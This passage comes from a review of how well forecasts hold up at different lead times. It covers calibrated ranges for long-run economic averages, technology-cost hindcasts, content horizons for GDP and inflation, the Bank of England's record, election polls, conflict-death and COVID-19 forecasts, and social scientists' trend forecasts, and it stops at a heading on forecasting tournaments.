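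At 10 and 25 years, the autoregression and the model with unknown persistence were reasonably well calibrated for stationary variables, as was the random walk for non-stationary ones. The random walk's coverage at 25 years varied widely between series, but Lunsford and West still consider it acceptable because outcomes were spread fairly evenly over the whole forecast distribution. These models probably succeeded because they roughly match how long shocks last, and because 48 years of data contain several ten-year periods and almost two 25-year ones from which to judge how much averages over those lengths of time vary.

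The success of these ranges depends on choosing the right model. For non-stationary variables, an autoregression's intervals covered only 40 percent of outcomes at 25 years. A random walk's intervals covered nearly all outcomes for stationary variables because they were enormous. The model that treats persistence as unknown should spare forecasters this choice, but it did no better than the autoregression on non-stationary variables. Lunsford and West used it without Müller and Watson's final step of widening the intervals, which would probably have raised its coverage.

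No model was well calibrated at 50 years. The forecast period was then longer than the shortest records behind the forecasts, so those records contained no complete 50-year average. The test is also very weak at that lead time. Each series typically has 53 fifty-year forecasts, but at most two of them don't overlap. The limit rises to four for 25-year forecasts and ten for 10-year forecasts.

A century of test data contains only two separate fifty-year periods. Even a perfectly calibrated 68 percent interval would contain both outcomes 46 percent of the time, only one 44 percent of the time and neither 10 percent of the time. Coverage would therefore vary greatly between series even if the model were correct. Adding countries helps less than it seems to, because the world wars, the Depression and the inflation of the 1970s affected most of them at the same time. A century of data can't establish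 that fifty-year ranges are reliable, and it gives little information about why they fail.

Lunsford and West chose 68 percent intervals because outcomes in the tails are too rare to check. Their results are therefore little help in judging 90 or 95 percent ranges, which matter more to a pension fund worried about a disastrous few decades.

### Hindcasts of technology costs

There are more separate histories of technologies than of countries. Farmer and Lafond used 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They estimated the drift and volatility of each technology's cost from six years of data, forecast its cost in every later year up to 20 years ahead, and repeated this from later starting dates, which gave 6,391 forecasts. To combine the forecast errors, they divided each one by the technology's estimated volatility, because the same percentage error is far more surprising for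 milk than for laser diodes.

They compared the errors with those in thousands of simulated datasets of the same size. Assuming independent shocks, the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the actual ones. With a carry-over of 0.63 from one year's shock to the next, the actual errors fell within the range covering 95 percent of the simulations at every lead time, though only barely at one year. The distribution of errors also matched the predicted one, so the model gave roughly the right chance of large misses as well as the right average.

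Farmer and Lafond chose the value 0.63 to fit these same errors, so matching the errors' overall size is not an independent test of the model. The shape of the error curve over 20 lead times is a better test, because adjusting a single parameter cannot fit every possible shape. Their direct estimates of the carry-over from the cost records averaged only about 0.25, which makes the ranges too narrow. The higher value may therefore be compensating for something the model ignores, such as changes in trend.

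The selection of technologies probably makes the results look better than they should. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. A forecaster could not have used this rule at the time, because it depends on later data. If a technology improved for ten years and then stalled, the rule could remove it, even though extending its trend would have produced a failed forecast. Farmer and Lafond repeated the test with random halves of the remaining 53 technologies and got similar results, but this doesn't show how including the 13 would have changed them.

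The sample is also narrow. About three quarters of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. Those series end just before the oil crises of the 1970s, which raised the cost of making many chemicals. The hindcasts are strong evidence that ranges can work for technologies that improve steadily, but much weaker evidence about technologies whose trend might change.

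### Later tests, including solar power

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested forecast ranges based on cumulative production instead of time. An experience curve assumes that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If that percentage is 20, a product that costs $100 will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. Across 51 products, errors grew roughly as their formula predicted. Forecasts based on production performed about as well as those based on time, because production of most products grew at a fairly steady rate. If growth is perfectly steady, the two models are the same.

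These hindcasts used the actual later production figures, which forecasters would not have had. They therefore test whether a range is right for a given amount of production, but leave out the uncertainty about production. A cost forecast for a particular year needs a wider range unless a government or company controls how much is built.

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues applied the method to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolyzers, which make hydrogen from water. They made forecasts from a series of past dates, again using the deployment that actually followed. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs were within the 95 percent ranges. Forecasts for electrolyzers were less accurate because the record was short and volatile, but their ranges were wide enough to allow for this.

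They also examined 2,905 projections of solar investment costs from the large models that inform climate policy. On average, the projections had costs falling by 2.6 percent a year between 2010 and 2020, and none had them falling by as much as 6 percent a year. Costs actually fell by 15 percent a year, or 80 percent over the decade. At 6 percent a year, they would have fallen by 46 percent. The modelers did not intend their projections as forecasts, but anyone who took the spread of scenarios as a measure of uncertainty would have been badly misled. The models shared assumptions, such as minimum costs and limits on how fast solar power could expand, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

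*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) reports a less favorable result for cost models. It compares past forecasts for six energy technologies with their actual costs in 2019. Ranges from statistical models contained the actual cost more often than experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer. But both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, which Meng and colleagues attribute to structural change in the energy sector, driven by policy as well as markets. One of the researchers warned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the study covered a single period and related technologies. The misses may therefore share a cause, which makes them weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses.

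### Calibration and width

Lunsford and West used the Winkler score, which penalizes width as well as misses, so lower scores are better. For a 68 percent interval, the score equals the width plus 6.25 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval. A range of 1 to 3 percent scores 2 if the outcome is 2.5 percent and 8.25 if it is 4 percent. A range of 0 to 4 percent scores 4 in both cases.

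The table shows how wide the intervals were compared with those of the model that treats years as independent.

| Variables | Model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Autoregression | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Stationary | Random walk | 6.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 |
| Non-stationary | Autoregression | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Non-stationary | Random walk | 2.9 | 6.5 | 12.3 |

For stationary variables, the autoregression's intervals were about 50 percent wider at 25 years than the independent-years model's, and they raised median coverage from 42 to 66 percent. This better calibration left the Winkler score almost unchanged. The random walk's score was five times as bad.

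For non-stationary variables, the random walk's score was about half that of the independent-years model at ten years, but only 17 percent lower at 25. At 25 years, the autoregression scored slightly better than the random walk, even though its intervals were much narrower and overconfident, containing only 40 percent of outcomes. The random walk's calibrated intervals are still the better choice for someone who needs to know the real chance of an extreme outcome.

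Critics can reasonably object that a calibrated range may be too wide to guide any action. Müller and Watson's 90 percent range for average US inflation over 25 years runs from −1.8 to 6.5 percent. After 25 years, a fixed pension of $1,000 a month would be worth about $1,570 in today's money at the bottom of the range and $210 at the top, a gap too wide to plan a household budget around.

The usual reply is that the width is useful information. A pension fund that sees this range learns that promising fixed dollar amounts is risky for its members, which a single forecast of 2.5 percent would hide. Comparing widths also shows a planner where a flexible plan is most valuable. The 67 percent range for average population growth over the same period is only 0.6 points wide, compared with 4.5 points for inflation.

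Narrower official ranges can give a false sense of security. The Social Security trustees' alternatives for long-run inflation are 1.2 points apart, less than a quarter of the width of Müller and Watson's 67 percent range for 75 years. Müller and Watson expect some readers to find their inflation ranges too wide, but point to Japan, where average inflation over ten years was below zero from 2003 through 2013. Their estimates are also similar to those implied by market prices. In 2011, prices of inflation contracts implied a 15 percent chance of falling prices on average over the next decade and a 30 percent chance of inflation above 4 percent, while their method gave 11 and 28 percent. This is only a rough check, because market prices also reflect what investors will pay for protection.

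The case for ranges holds only if their width reflects real uncertainty, since a range can pass a loose test just by being wide. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2024 study in which projected cost ranges for solar and wind overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. Readers can't tell how impressive that overlap is without knowing how wide the ranges were.

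### Ranges built from past errors

Müller and Watson, Lunsford and West, and Farmer and Lafond all calculate their ranges from a model's formula. A forecaster can instead collect the errors of earlier forecasts and assume that future errors will be similar. If past five-year forecasts of electricity sales had a typical error of 8 percent, a range of about 8 percent on either side of the new forecast should cover roughly two thirds of outcomes. This method works even when the forecast relied on judgment or on a model too complicated to analyze.

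The US government's annual energy projections include a main projection and several alternative scenarios, with no probabilities. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017), Kaack, Apt and colleagues used errors up to 2002 to build ranges for projections published from 2003 to 2014, covering 18 quantities such as natural gas prices and electricity sales. They scored each range for both calibration and narrowness. A bell curve centered on the official projection, with a spread taken from past errors, scored better than the range of published scenarios for all 18 quantities.

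The direction of past errors was much less useful than their size. When Kaack and colleagues corrected the projections for past bias, accuracy got worse for most quantities. Forecasters who had been too high in one period were not reliably too high in the next. For 10 of the 18 quantities, the official projection was less accurate than a forecast of no change, so users could get a better range even from projections that did not beat that benchmark.

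Past errors include the effects of poor judgment, bad data and breaks in trend, which formulas leave out. A formula also usually assumes that its model is correct. *The structure of technological learning* shows that several defensible models of electrolyzer costs give materially different projections even with the same assumed learning rate, so a range from any one model omits the disagreement between them. Forecasters should also avoid basing ranges on a model's errors on the data used to fit it. Farmer and Lafond mention several studies in which such ranges turned out too narrow, because the model had already been adjusted to those data.

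The main weakness of using past errors to set ranges is that few exist at long lead times. Kaack and colleagues had about 30 years of projections and ranked the methods mainly on lead times of two to nine years. A 30-year record contains only about ten forecasts that are at least 20 years old, all with overlapping periods, and none that are 50 years old. The errors may also change as technology, regulation and the forecasters' own models change. Formulas can produce a range for any lead time, but nobody can check the ranges for lead times longer than the record.

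Farmer and Lafond's method combines the two approaches, using a formula to set how quickly the range widens with lead time and past errors from many technologies to set its overall width. Forecasters can then give a range for a technology with a short record, provided it behaves like the others. They have far fewer comparable cases for a national economy or a pension system.

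## Measured skill in economics, elections, conflict and epidemics

Forecasters can rarely check ranges for several decades ahead, because so few periods of that length exist. Forecasts for the coming weeks, quarters or years can be scored against far more outcomes, so researchers can measure how far ahead they still beat simple forecasting methods. If skeptics are right that small accidents quickly outweigh everything else, skill should disappear early on nearly every subject. Meliorists expect it to last much longer on some subjects than on others.

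### Content horizons in US and Canadian data

Galbraith and Tkacz estimated content horizons for 19 US and Canadian economic series, with data from 1969 to early 2004. They began with models fitted to the first half of each record, forecast the second half up to 36 months or 16 quarters ahead, and compared the errors with those from forecasting the long-run average. They also calculated the theoretical skill of an autoregression, allowing for estimation error. The table gives the longest lead time at which the forecasts' squared error was still at least 5 percent lower than that of the long-run average.

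| Series | Autoregression, in theory | Best method in the test |
|---|---|---|
| US and Canadian GDP growth, quarterly | 1 quarter | 1 quarter |
| US industrial production growth, monthly | 1 month | 1 month |
| US real disposable income growth, monthly | 0 months | 0 months |
| US three-month real interest rate | 13 months | 28 months |
| Canadian current account balance, as a share of GDP | 9 quarters | 14 quarters |
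| Canadian government budget balance, as a share of GDP | 8 quarters | 7 quarters |
| US government budget balance, as a share of GDP | 16 quarters or more | 16 quarters or more |
| US and Canadian inflation, monthly | 36 months or more | 36 months or more |

GDP growth has a short forecast horizon, as one would expect of a series whose deviations from its average fade quickly. If a third of one quarter's deviation carries over to the next, an autoregression has a skill of 0.11 one quarter ahead and 0.01 two quarters ahead. Budget balances and inflation stay high or low for years, so their latest values are much more useful for forecasting.

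Some of these figures depend heavily on the threshold. In the test, the horizon for the US three-month real interest rate was 28 months at a threshold of 5 percent but 4 months at 10 percent. The long horizons are also imprecise. Where substantial skill remained at the longest lead time, its standard error was about 0.15 to 0.20, so the true skill could easily be zero when the estimate is 0.2.

Galbraith and Tkacz warn that a change in a series' average can make its horizon look too long, and they suspect that this has happened with inflation. Suppose inflation varies around 7 percent for twenty years and then around 3 percent for another twenty, with a standard deviation of 1 point and each year's deviation independent of the others. In the second period, a forecaster who always predicts 3 percent has a mean squared error of 1, while predicting the average of the whole record, 5 percent,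 gives an error of 5. Against that benchmark, the forecaster's skill is 0.8 at every lead time, although the forecaster knows only that the average has changed. Against a benchmark of 3 percent, the skill would be zero.

### Whether richer models see further

Some of the models in this test used much more information than a series' own past. They compressed 203 quarterly economic series for the United States, and 229 for Canada, into at most four common factors and forecast from those. Galbraith and Tkacz found that the horizons did not differ radically between methods. Where the factor models and autoregressions were similarly accurate, averaging their forecasts usually reduced the error.

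Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith had reached a similar result in 2003. Richer models made forecasts more accurate within the content horizon but did not appreciably extend it. This is plausible for a series like GDP growth, because an extra indicator such as building permits can show where the economy is now and what builders will do in the next few months, but it contains little information about next year's shocks.

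Economists still often forecast well past these horizons. Galbraith and Tkacz recorded the longest lead time in each of about eighty published studies. The median was eight quarters for US GDP and 36 months for US industrial production, compared with content horizons of about one quarter and one month. They point out that such forecasts can be reasonable, because a good forecast for a distant date may be close to the long-run average. But readers can be misled unless they are told that the figure is an average.

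### Why yearly growth looks easier to predict

Newspapers usually report growth and inflation over the past year. These figures seem predictable much further ahead than quarterly ones, mostly because successive yearly figures overlap. A forecaster who predicts growth over the year ending next quarter already knows three of the four quarters in it.

If quarterly growth were completely unpredictable, with the same variance every quarter, the best forecast of yearly growth one quarter ahead would have a skill of 0.75, because only one of the four quarters would be unknown. Skill would fall to 0.5 at two quarters, 0.25 at three and zero at four, so a forecaster with no insight into the economy would have a content horizon of three quarters.

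Breitung and Knüppel note that Galbraith and Tkacz's forecasts of quarterly GDP growth have little content beyond one quarter, while for year-on-year growth the horizon is about four quarters. Another study they mention found that forecasts of annual growth were informative up to six quarters ahead. These results are compatible, and which one is relevant to a planner depends on the quantity the planner needs. A finance ministry that needs this year's total tax revenue can make good use of the quarters that have already happened, but a firm deciding whether to hire workers for next winter cannot.

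### Professional forecasts of growth and inflation

Breitung and Knüppel developed statistical tests to find the longest lead time at which forecasts contain information. They applied the tests to the average forecasts of professional economists, which the company Consensus Economics collects every quarter for up to six quarters ahead. The sample covered the G7 countries and the euro area from 1996 to early 2016, with at most 79 quarters for each series.

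One test, the error test, checks whether the forecasts' mean squared error is convincingly smaller than the variance of the outcomes. The benchmark is therefore the average outcome over the test period, which forecasters didn't yet know. The other, the correlation test, checks whether outcomes tended to be higher when forecasts were higher. The table gives the last informative lead time in quarters, as the median across economies with the range in parentheses. Zero means the current quarter, and −1 means that even forecasts of the current quarter were uninformative.

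| Target | Error test | Correlation test |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly GDP growth | 1.5 (1 to 3) | 2 (1 to 5) |
| Year-on-year inflation | 3 (2 to 5) | 3 (3 to 4) |
| Quarterly growth in private consumption | 0.5 (−1 to 3) | 3 (0 to 5) |
| Quarterly change in three-month interest rates | 2 (0 to 3) | 2 (0 to 6) |

The inflation result is less impressive than it looks because the economists submitted their forecasts late in the quarter, when they already knew part of that quarter's inflation. Since a yearly rate covers four quarters, this knowledge alone should make their forecasts informative for three quarters. Breitung and Knüppel conclude that forecasters had substantial difficulty predicting inflation. In 2016 the longer-range forecasts for US inflation settled at about 2.3 percent, almost exactly the average of the test period.

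The two tests disagree most about consumption, probably because many of those forecasts were biased. Suppose growth has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and every forecast is exactly 1 point too high. The forecasts are perfectly correlated with the outcomes, but their mean squared error is 1, four times the error from always forecasting average growth. A user who knew about the bias could correct the forecasts by subtracting a point, but a user who took them literally would do better with the average.

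Some events make inflation predictable further ahead. Breitung and Knüppel left out periods in which Japan and the United Kingdom made large changes to their sales taxes, which governments usually announce well in advance. With those periods included, forecasts of Japanese inflation were informative at all six quarterly horizons. This fits the meliorist view that skill lasts where the cause of a change is already in place.

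The two sets of GDP horizons also start at different points. Galbraith and Tkacz count from the last quarter with data, so a lead time of one quarter is roughly the quarter in progress. Breitung and Knüppel count from the quarter in progress, so their two-quarter horizon falls about three quarters after the latest data. Professional forecasts therefore seem to keep their skill somewhat further ahead than the statistical models' forecasts, perhaps because professional forecasters also use surveys and news. The periods and criteria differ too, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

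### Why undetected skill may still exist

When a test finds no skill at a lead time, either the forecasts contain no information or the sample is too small to reveal it. Forecasts that have a correlation of 0.2 with outcomes have a skill of 0.04 if forecasters scale them properly. With 79 independent observations, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.11, and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level would miss this skill nearly half the time. Overlapping forecasts contain less information than the same number of independent ones, so the real chance of missing it is higher.

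Breitung and Knüppel checked their tests on simulated series for which they knew the true answer. In one case, forecasts were informative only one period ahead. The correlation test detected this in 61 percent of simulations with 50 forecasts and 81 percent with 100. The Diebold–Mariano test, an older and widely used comparison of forecast errors, detected it in only 12 and 20 percent, respectively.

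In another case the series was a first-order autoregression, so the latest value contained some information about all four lead times tested. The correlation test detected this information at all four in about 1 percent of simulations, and most often only at the first. A researcher with such data would usually report a horizon of one period, although the true horizon is at least four.

The missed skill was of little practical use. From the second period on, the forecasts' squared error was slightly larger than the variance of the outcomes, because errors in estimating the model outweighed the little information that remained. A longer record would let forecasters estimate the model better and use some of that information. "No detectable skill after two quarters" therefore means that any remaining skill is probably small for forecasts of this kind, but it does not rule out better forecasts.

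### The Bank of England's record

Central banks publish forecasts further ahead than most private economists do. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) covers forecasts from February 2015 to August 2025, up to three years ahead. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in percentage points. Growth, inflation and wage growth are year-on-year rates.

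| Target and period | Current quarter | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 2015–19 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Inflation, 2022–25 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| GDP growth, 2015–19 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| GDP growth, 2022–25 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Unemployment rate, 2015–19 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Unemployment rate, 2022–25 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Before the pandemic, inflation forecasts three years ahead were as accurate as those one year ahead. A forecaster who used these errors to set a range would have given inflation a two-in-three chance of falling within about 0.6 points of the two-year-ahead forecast. In the later period the typical error was eight times as large. Inflation reached 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 points above the forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank attributes about half of that miss to energy prices after Russia invaded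 Ukraine. Supporters of ranges can answer that five calm years are too few to base a range on, as the short-record formulas imply.

Large errors do not by themselves show a lack of skill, because the energy shock hurt simple forecasts too. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, compared the Bank's inflation forecasts with several statistical models that used only the data available at the time. They report the ratio of each model's typical error to the Bank's. Converted into skill, their results are:

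| Quarters ahead | Skill against an autoregression | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The same Bank forecasts have almost no skill after two years when measured against an autoregression, but still have a skill of about a half after three years when measured against a no-change forecast. When inflation was 10 percent, the no-change forecast for three years later was also 10 percent, while the Bank and the autoregression both forecast a fall. An autoregression's forecast is close to the average of past data at long lead times, so the first column shows that the Bank could predict little about inflation two years ahead beyond a return to normal.

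When the Bank's economic model was run mechanically, with the same assumptions about interest rates and energy prices, its typical errors were 8 to 9 percent smaller than those of the published inflation forecasts at two and three years ahead. Up to one year ahead, it was about as accurate as the published forecasts. The Bank's staff add judgment to such models, but this comparison provides no evidence that judgment made the inflation forecasts more accurate.

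For GDP growth, the Bank's forecasts had about 40 percent less squared error than an autoregression at one year ahead and no advantage at two or three. For unemployment, the autoregression was more accurate up to one year ahead, partly because the government repeatedly changed the end date of its pandemic wage subsidies, but the Bank's forecasts had a skill of about 0.3 to 0.4 at two and three years. This skill at longer lead times may be real or may be luck, because the decade contains only three separate three-year periods and the surge in inflation dominates the squared errors in one of them.

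Coroneo's *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors. According to Abiry and colleagues, the Bank consistently beat the statistical models in Coroneo's comparison, but it systematically beat other professional forecasters only one year ahead.

*An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts, 2004–17* (Celasun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found little bias in the International Monetary Fund's short-term growth forecasts, but those for two to five years ahead tended to be too high. Errors in yearly growth add up. If forecasts are half a percentage point too high each year for five years, the economy ends up about 2.5 percent smaller than forecast, and tax revenue falls short by roughly the same proportion.

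### Polls before elections

An election has a fixed date, so researchers can compare many elections at the same number of days before the vote. Jennings, Lewis-Beck and Wlezien did this in *Election Forecasting* (2020), using more than 26,000 polls from 338 elections in 44 countries between 1942 and 2014. They measured errors in each party's or candidate's share of the vote, up to 200 days before the election.

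A forecaster can use polls in two ways. The simpler is to take the poll figure as the forecast. The other is to estimate from past elections how much of a candidate's lead over their party's normal vote share usually lasts until election day. Suppose a candidate whose party normally wins 50 percent has 60 percent in the polls six months before the vote, and half of such leads usually disappears. The adjusted forecast is then 55 percent.

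Their unusual benchmark was the accuracy of polls from the last day before the election. They looked for the earliest date from which polls were no longer measurably worse than that, and asked how much earlier a forecaster could use polls by accepting some extra error. The table gives the results in days before the election. The average error of raw polls on the last day was 2.0 points for all elections and 2.5 for US presidential ones. For adjusted polls, the typical errors were 3.2 and 3.0 points, on a measure that gives more weight to large errors.

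| Extra error accepted | All elections, raw polls | All elections, adjusted polls | US presidential, raw polls | US presidential, adjusted polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 16 | 6 | 48 |
| 0.5 points | 27 | 104 | 14 | 86 |
| 1 point | 93 | over 200 | 19 | over 200 |
| 2 points | over 200 | over 200 | 89 | over 200 |

Polls evidently lose accuracy fairly slowly as lead time grows. A forecaster who adjusts them can predict vote shares more than three months ahead with only slightly more error than on the eve of the election. Raw polls lose accuracy faster for presidential elections than for legislative ones. If 1 extra point of error is acceptable, they can be used from 57 days before a presidential vote, compared with 137 days before a legislative one. Jennings and colleagues suggest that this is because voters' attachments to parties last, while presidential candidates may be unfamiliar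 until late in the campaign.

The dates in the first row are somewhat suspect. Each marks when the lower end of a confidence interval falls to the final day's error, which is when the difference from that error stops being detectable. With fewer elections, the interval is wider, so the date comes earlier in the campaign. The US presidential sample has only 16 elections, which may partly explain why its date for adjusted polls is 48 days before the vote, compared with 16 days for all elections.

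Jennings and colleagues also tested their dates for raw polls on five elections in the United States, Britain and France from 2015 to 2017. The average error fell from about 2.8 points on the chosen date, 6 to 18 days before the vote, to about 2.2 on the final day. They consider this 0.6-point drop small, but it is more than a fifth of the error and a large part of the accuracy a forecaster needs in a close race. Waiting until the final day improved the forecast in four of the elections and made it worse in the 2016 US presidential election.

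None of this shows at what lead time polls stop beating a simple forecast, such as each party's result at the previous election. Jennings and colleagues found some relationship between polls and results even 900 days before the vote, but much of it may exist only because large parties tend to stay large. LSE's *The latest poll showing Trump leading Biden is too far out* (2023) applied their work to a poll taken a year before the 2024 US election and argued that the poll had little value as a forecast. Trump won, although against a different opponent, but one correct result is not evidence that polls taken so early have skill.

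### Deaths in armed conflict

Conflict forecasters face a different difficulty, because most places have no deaths from fighting in most months. The research project VIEWS publishes monthly forecasts of such deaths for up to 36 months ahead. In its 2023/24 prediction challenge, teams gave a probability distribution for the number of deaths in each country for every month from July 2024 to June 2025. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes one entry. All teams had to submit by the end of June 2024, and the organizers stored the forecasts until the outcomes were known, which prevented the adjustments with hindsight that can exaggerate the skill of a hindcast.

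The organizers provided several benchmarks, which *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) lists:

- No deaths anywhere, in any month.
- The same country's last 12 monthly totals, each treated as equally likely.
- For small areas on a map grid, the last 12 monthly totals of the area and its immediate neighbors.
- Monthly totals drawn at random from any country in the world over the past 20 years.

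To beat the benchmark drawn from worldwide data, a forecast only has to identify which countries are at war, and it could keep its skill for years because wars often last. To beat the benchmark based on a country's own last 12 months, it has to predict when fighting will intensify or stop, which is what a relief agency most wants to know.

A forecast of permanent peace can be hard to beat by much. Suppose a country had 120 deaths in one month of the past year and none in the other eleven, and each future month has the same one-in-twelve chance of 120 deaths. A common measure for such forecasts is the continuous ranked probability score, which equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. The no-deaths forecast has an average score of 10. A forecast based on the last 12 months gives the correct probability of violence but scores about 9.2, only 8 percent better. A useful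 warning may therefore improve the score only slightly, and a good score may come mostly from peaceful months.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests a newer model against the VIEWS forecasts in Africa and the Middle East. The model uses the previous 12 months of deaths to forecast the next six, over four half-years in 2022 and 2023. Its developers chose six months because they thought three might be too short for a warning system and twelve would probably exceed the limit of reliable prediction. The test covers only six-month periods, so it cannot confirm either judgment. It may also put the VIEWS forecasts at a disadvantage, because they were optimized for 36 months.

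Conflict forecasts are therefore weak evidence in the dispute between skeptics and meliorists. The models of political instability that lost accuracy after 2004 show that patterns learned from past conflicts can stop working, but not how many months ahead a new forecast has skill.

### Cases and deaths in an epidemic

Epidemics can grow or shrink by a constant proportion each week, so a small error in the growth rate compounds. If a forecaster overestimates the weekly growth factor by 10 percent, the forecast is 46 percent too high after four weeks and more than twice the true figure after eight. Turning points cause larger errors. If cases have been rising by 20 percent a week and begin to fall by 20 percent a week just after the forecast, extending the trend gives five times the true figure after four weeks, while a forecast of no change gives 2.4 times the true figure.

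The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups, starting in April 2020. Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated 27 models that had regularly forecast deaths up to October 2021. About two thirds of them were more accurate than a simple baseline that assumed no change from the latest week. Combining the groups' forecasts gave the most consistently accurate results. Forecasts 20 weeks ahead had errors three to five times as large as forecasts one week ahead.

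That increase is close to the 4.5-fold growth in a random walk's typical error between one and 20 weeks. But the increase doesn't measure skill at 20 weeks, because the baseline's error also grows.

Cases were harder to predict than deaths. Velma Lopez and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, one to four weeks ahead, from August 2020 to December 2021. Most models beat the baseline overall, but the forecasts were least reliable during the growth phases of the three largest waves, when hospitals most needed a warning. In those phases, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the 95 percent prediction intervals.

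Katharine Sherratt and colleagues (2023) examined combined forecasts for 32 European countries. As lead time grew from one to four weeks, forecasts of cases became less accurate, but forecasts of deaths stayed about as accurate. This is probably because people who die of COVID-19 have usually been infected for several weeks, so reported cases already contain much of the information about next month's deaths. Future cases depend on infections that have not happened yet, and on how people and governments respond to current infections.

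### Social scientists' forecasts of social trends

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested whether researchers who study a subject forecast it better than a simple formula does. The test covered 12 US trends, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, 86 teams received monthly data for January 2017 to March 2020 and forecast each of the next 12 months. In November, 120 teams received newer data and forecast the six months to April 2021.

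The three benchmarks were the historical average, a random walk and a straight-line trend. The social scientists were significantly more accurate than all three on only one of the 12 trends in the first round, explicit bias about women and careers, and on five in the second. Beating all three is hard because one of them usually turns out to suit the series. The scientists beat the average of the three benchmarks on three trends in the first round and seven in the second.

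The Collaborative also asked 802 members of the public to make the first set of forecasts. The scientists were no more accurate overall than the public, though they did better on four trends. Forecasts that used past data were more accurate than those based only on theory or intuition, and simple statistical models beat complicated ones. Teams did somewhat better if a member had published on the subject, but their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

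The Collaborative expressed errors as multiples of the average error of a one-month-ahead no-change forecast in the earlier data. Even a good forecast can have a value above 1. If a trend is a random walk, shocks accumulate, so the best possible forecast has a value of about 2.1 for lead times of two to seven months and 3.2 for eight to thirteen months.

In the first round, errors fell with lead time, from an average of 3.16 for the first six months to 2.59 for the last six. The pandemic had pushed many trends away from their usual levels, and by winter they had started to return. Forecasters who had stayed close to the old data were therefore more wrong about the summer than about the following spring. This result reflects how unusual the summer of 2020 was and does not mean distant months are easier to predict.

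Comparing forecasts of the same months made at different dates is a fairer way to measure the effect of lead time. For November 2020 to April 2021, teams that took part in both rounds had an average error of 2.54 in their first forecasts. Their second forecasts, made half a year later, had an average error of 1.99, which is 22 percent lower. The Collaborative attributes the improvement to new pandemic data rather than the shorter lead time, but a shorter lead time helps mainly by letting forecasters see more of what has happened.

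### Comparing the lead times

The evidence on GDP growth supports the skeptics more than many published forecasts would suggest, since skill against the average is small or undetectable within a year. The large differences between series support the meliorists, though some of the longest horizons may result from a change in the average. None of these tests extends beyond four years, so they cannot settle how much skill forecasts have at ten or twenty-five. They also provide little evidence on whether long-range forecasts work as ranges, though they do show that a range based on a few calm years can fail badly.

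The rows below don't rank the subjects, because their benchmarks and samples differ. A two-year-ahead forecast of UK inflation has almost no skill against one benchmark and a skill above 0.5 against another. Poll errors are measured against later polls, which are much harder to match than an average. "Undetected" also means different things in a sample of 79 quarters and in a single year of social trends.

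| Target | Benchmark | Lead time at which skill was small or undetected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly GDP growth, US and Canada | Long-run average | Below 5 percent after 1 quarter | Galbraith and Tkacz |
| Monthly inflation, US and Canada | Long-run average | Not reached by 36 months | Galbraith and Tkacz |
| Quarterly GDP growth, G7 and euro area | Average of the test period | Undetected after about 2 quarters | Breitung and Knüppel |
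| Year-on-year inflation, G7 and euro area | Average of the test period | Undetected after about 3 quarters | Breitung and Knüppel |
| Year-on-year inflation, UK | Autoregression | About 4 percent at 2 years | Abiry and colleagues |
| Year-on-year inflation, UK | No change | Not reached by 3 years | Abiry and colleagues |
| Year-on-year GDP growth, UK | Autoregression | About zero at 2 years | Bank of England |
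| Vote shares from raw polls, 44 countries | Polls on the last day | Measurably less accurate more than 6 days before the vote | Jennings and colleagues |
| Conflict deaths, Africa and the Middle East | None for this limit | 12 months judged too far, but not tested | *The geometry of conflict* |
| COVID-19 cases, US | No change | Most models beat it at 1 to 4 weeks, but unreliable in growth phases | Lopez and colleagues |
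| 12 US social trends, forecasts for a year | Average, random walk and trend | No clear advantage over all three on 11 of 12 trends | Forecasting Collaborative |
| 12 US social trends, forecasts for six months | Average, random walk and trend | No clear advantage over all three on 7 of 12 trends | Forecasting Collaborative |

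## What forecasting tournaments show about people and AI systems

Most tests of economic, election and epidemic forecasts look no more than a few years ahead. People who need a forecast for 2045 therefore often turn to someone with a good short-term record, assuming that skill over six months carries over to twenty years. Skeptics can accept that some people are good at short-term forecasting and still deny that this helps with 2045.

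### Why old forecasts are hard to score

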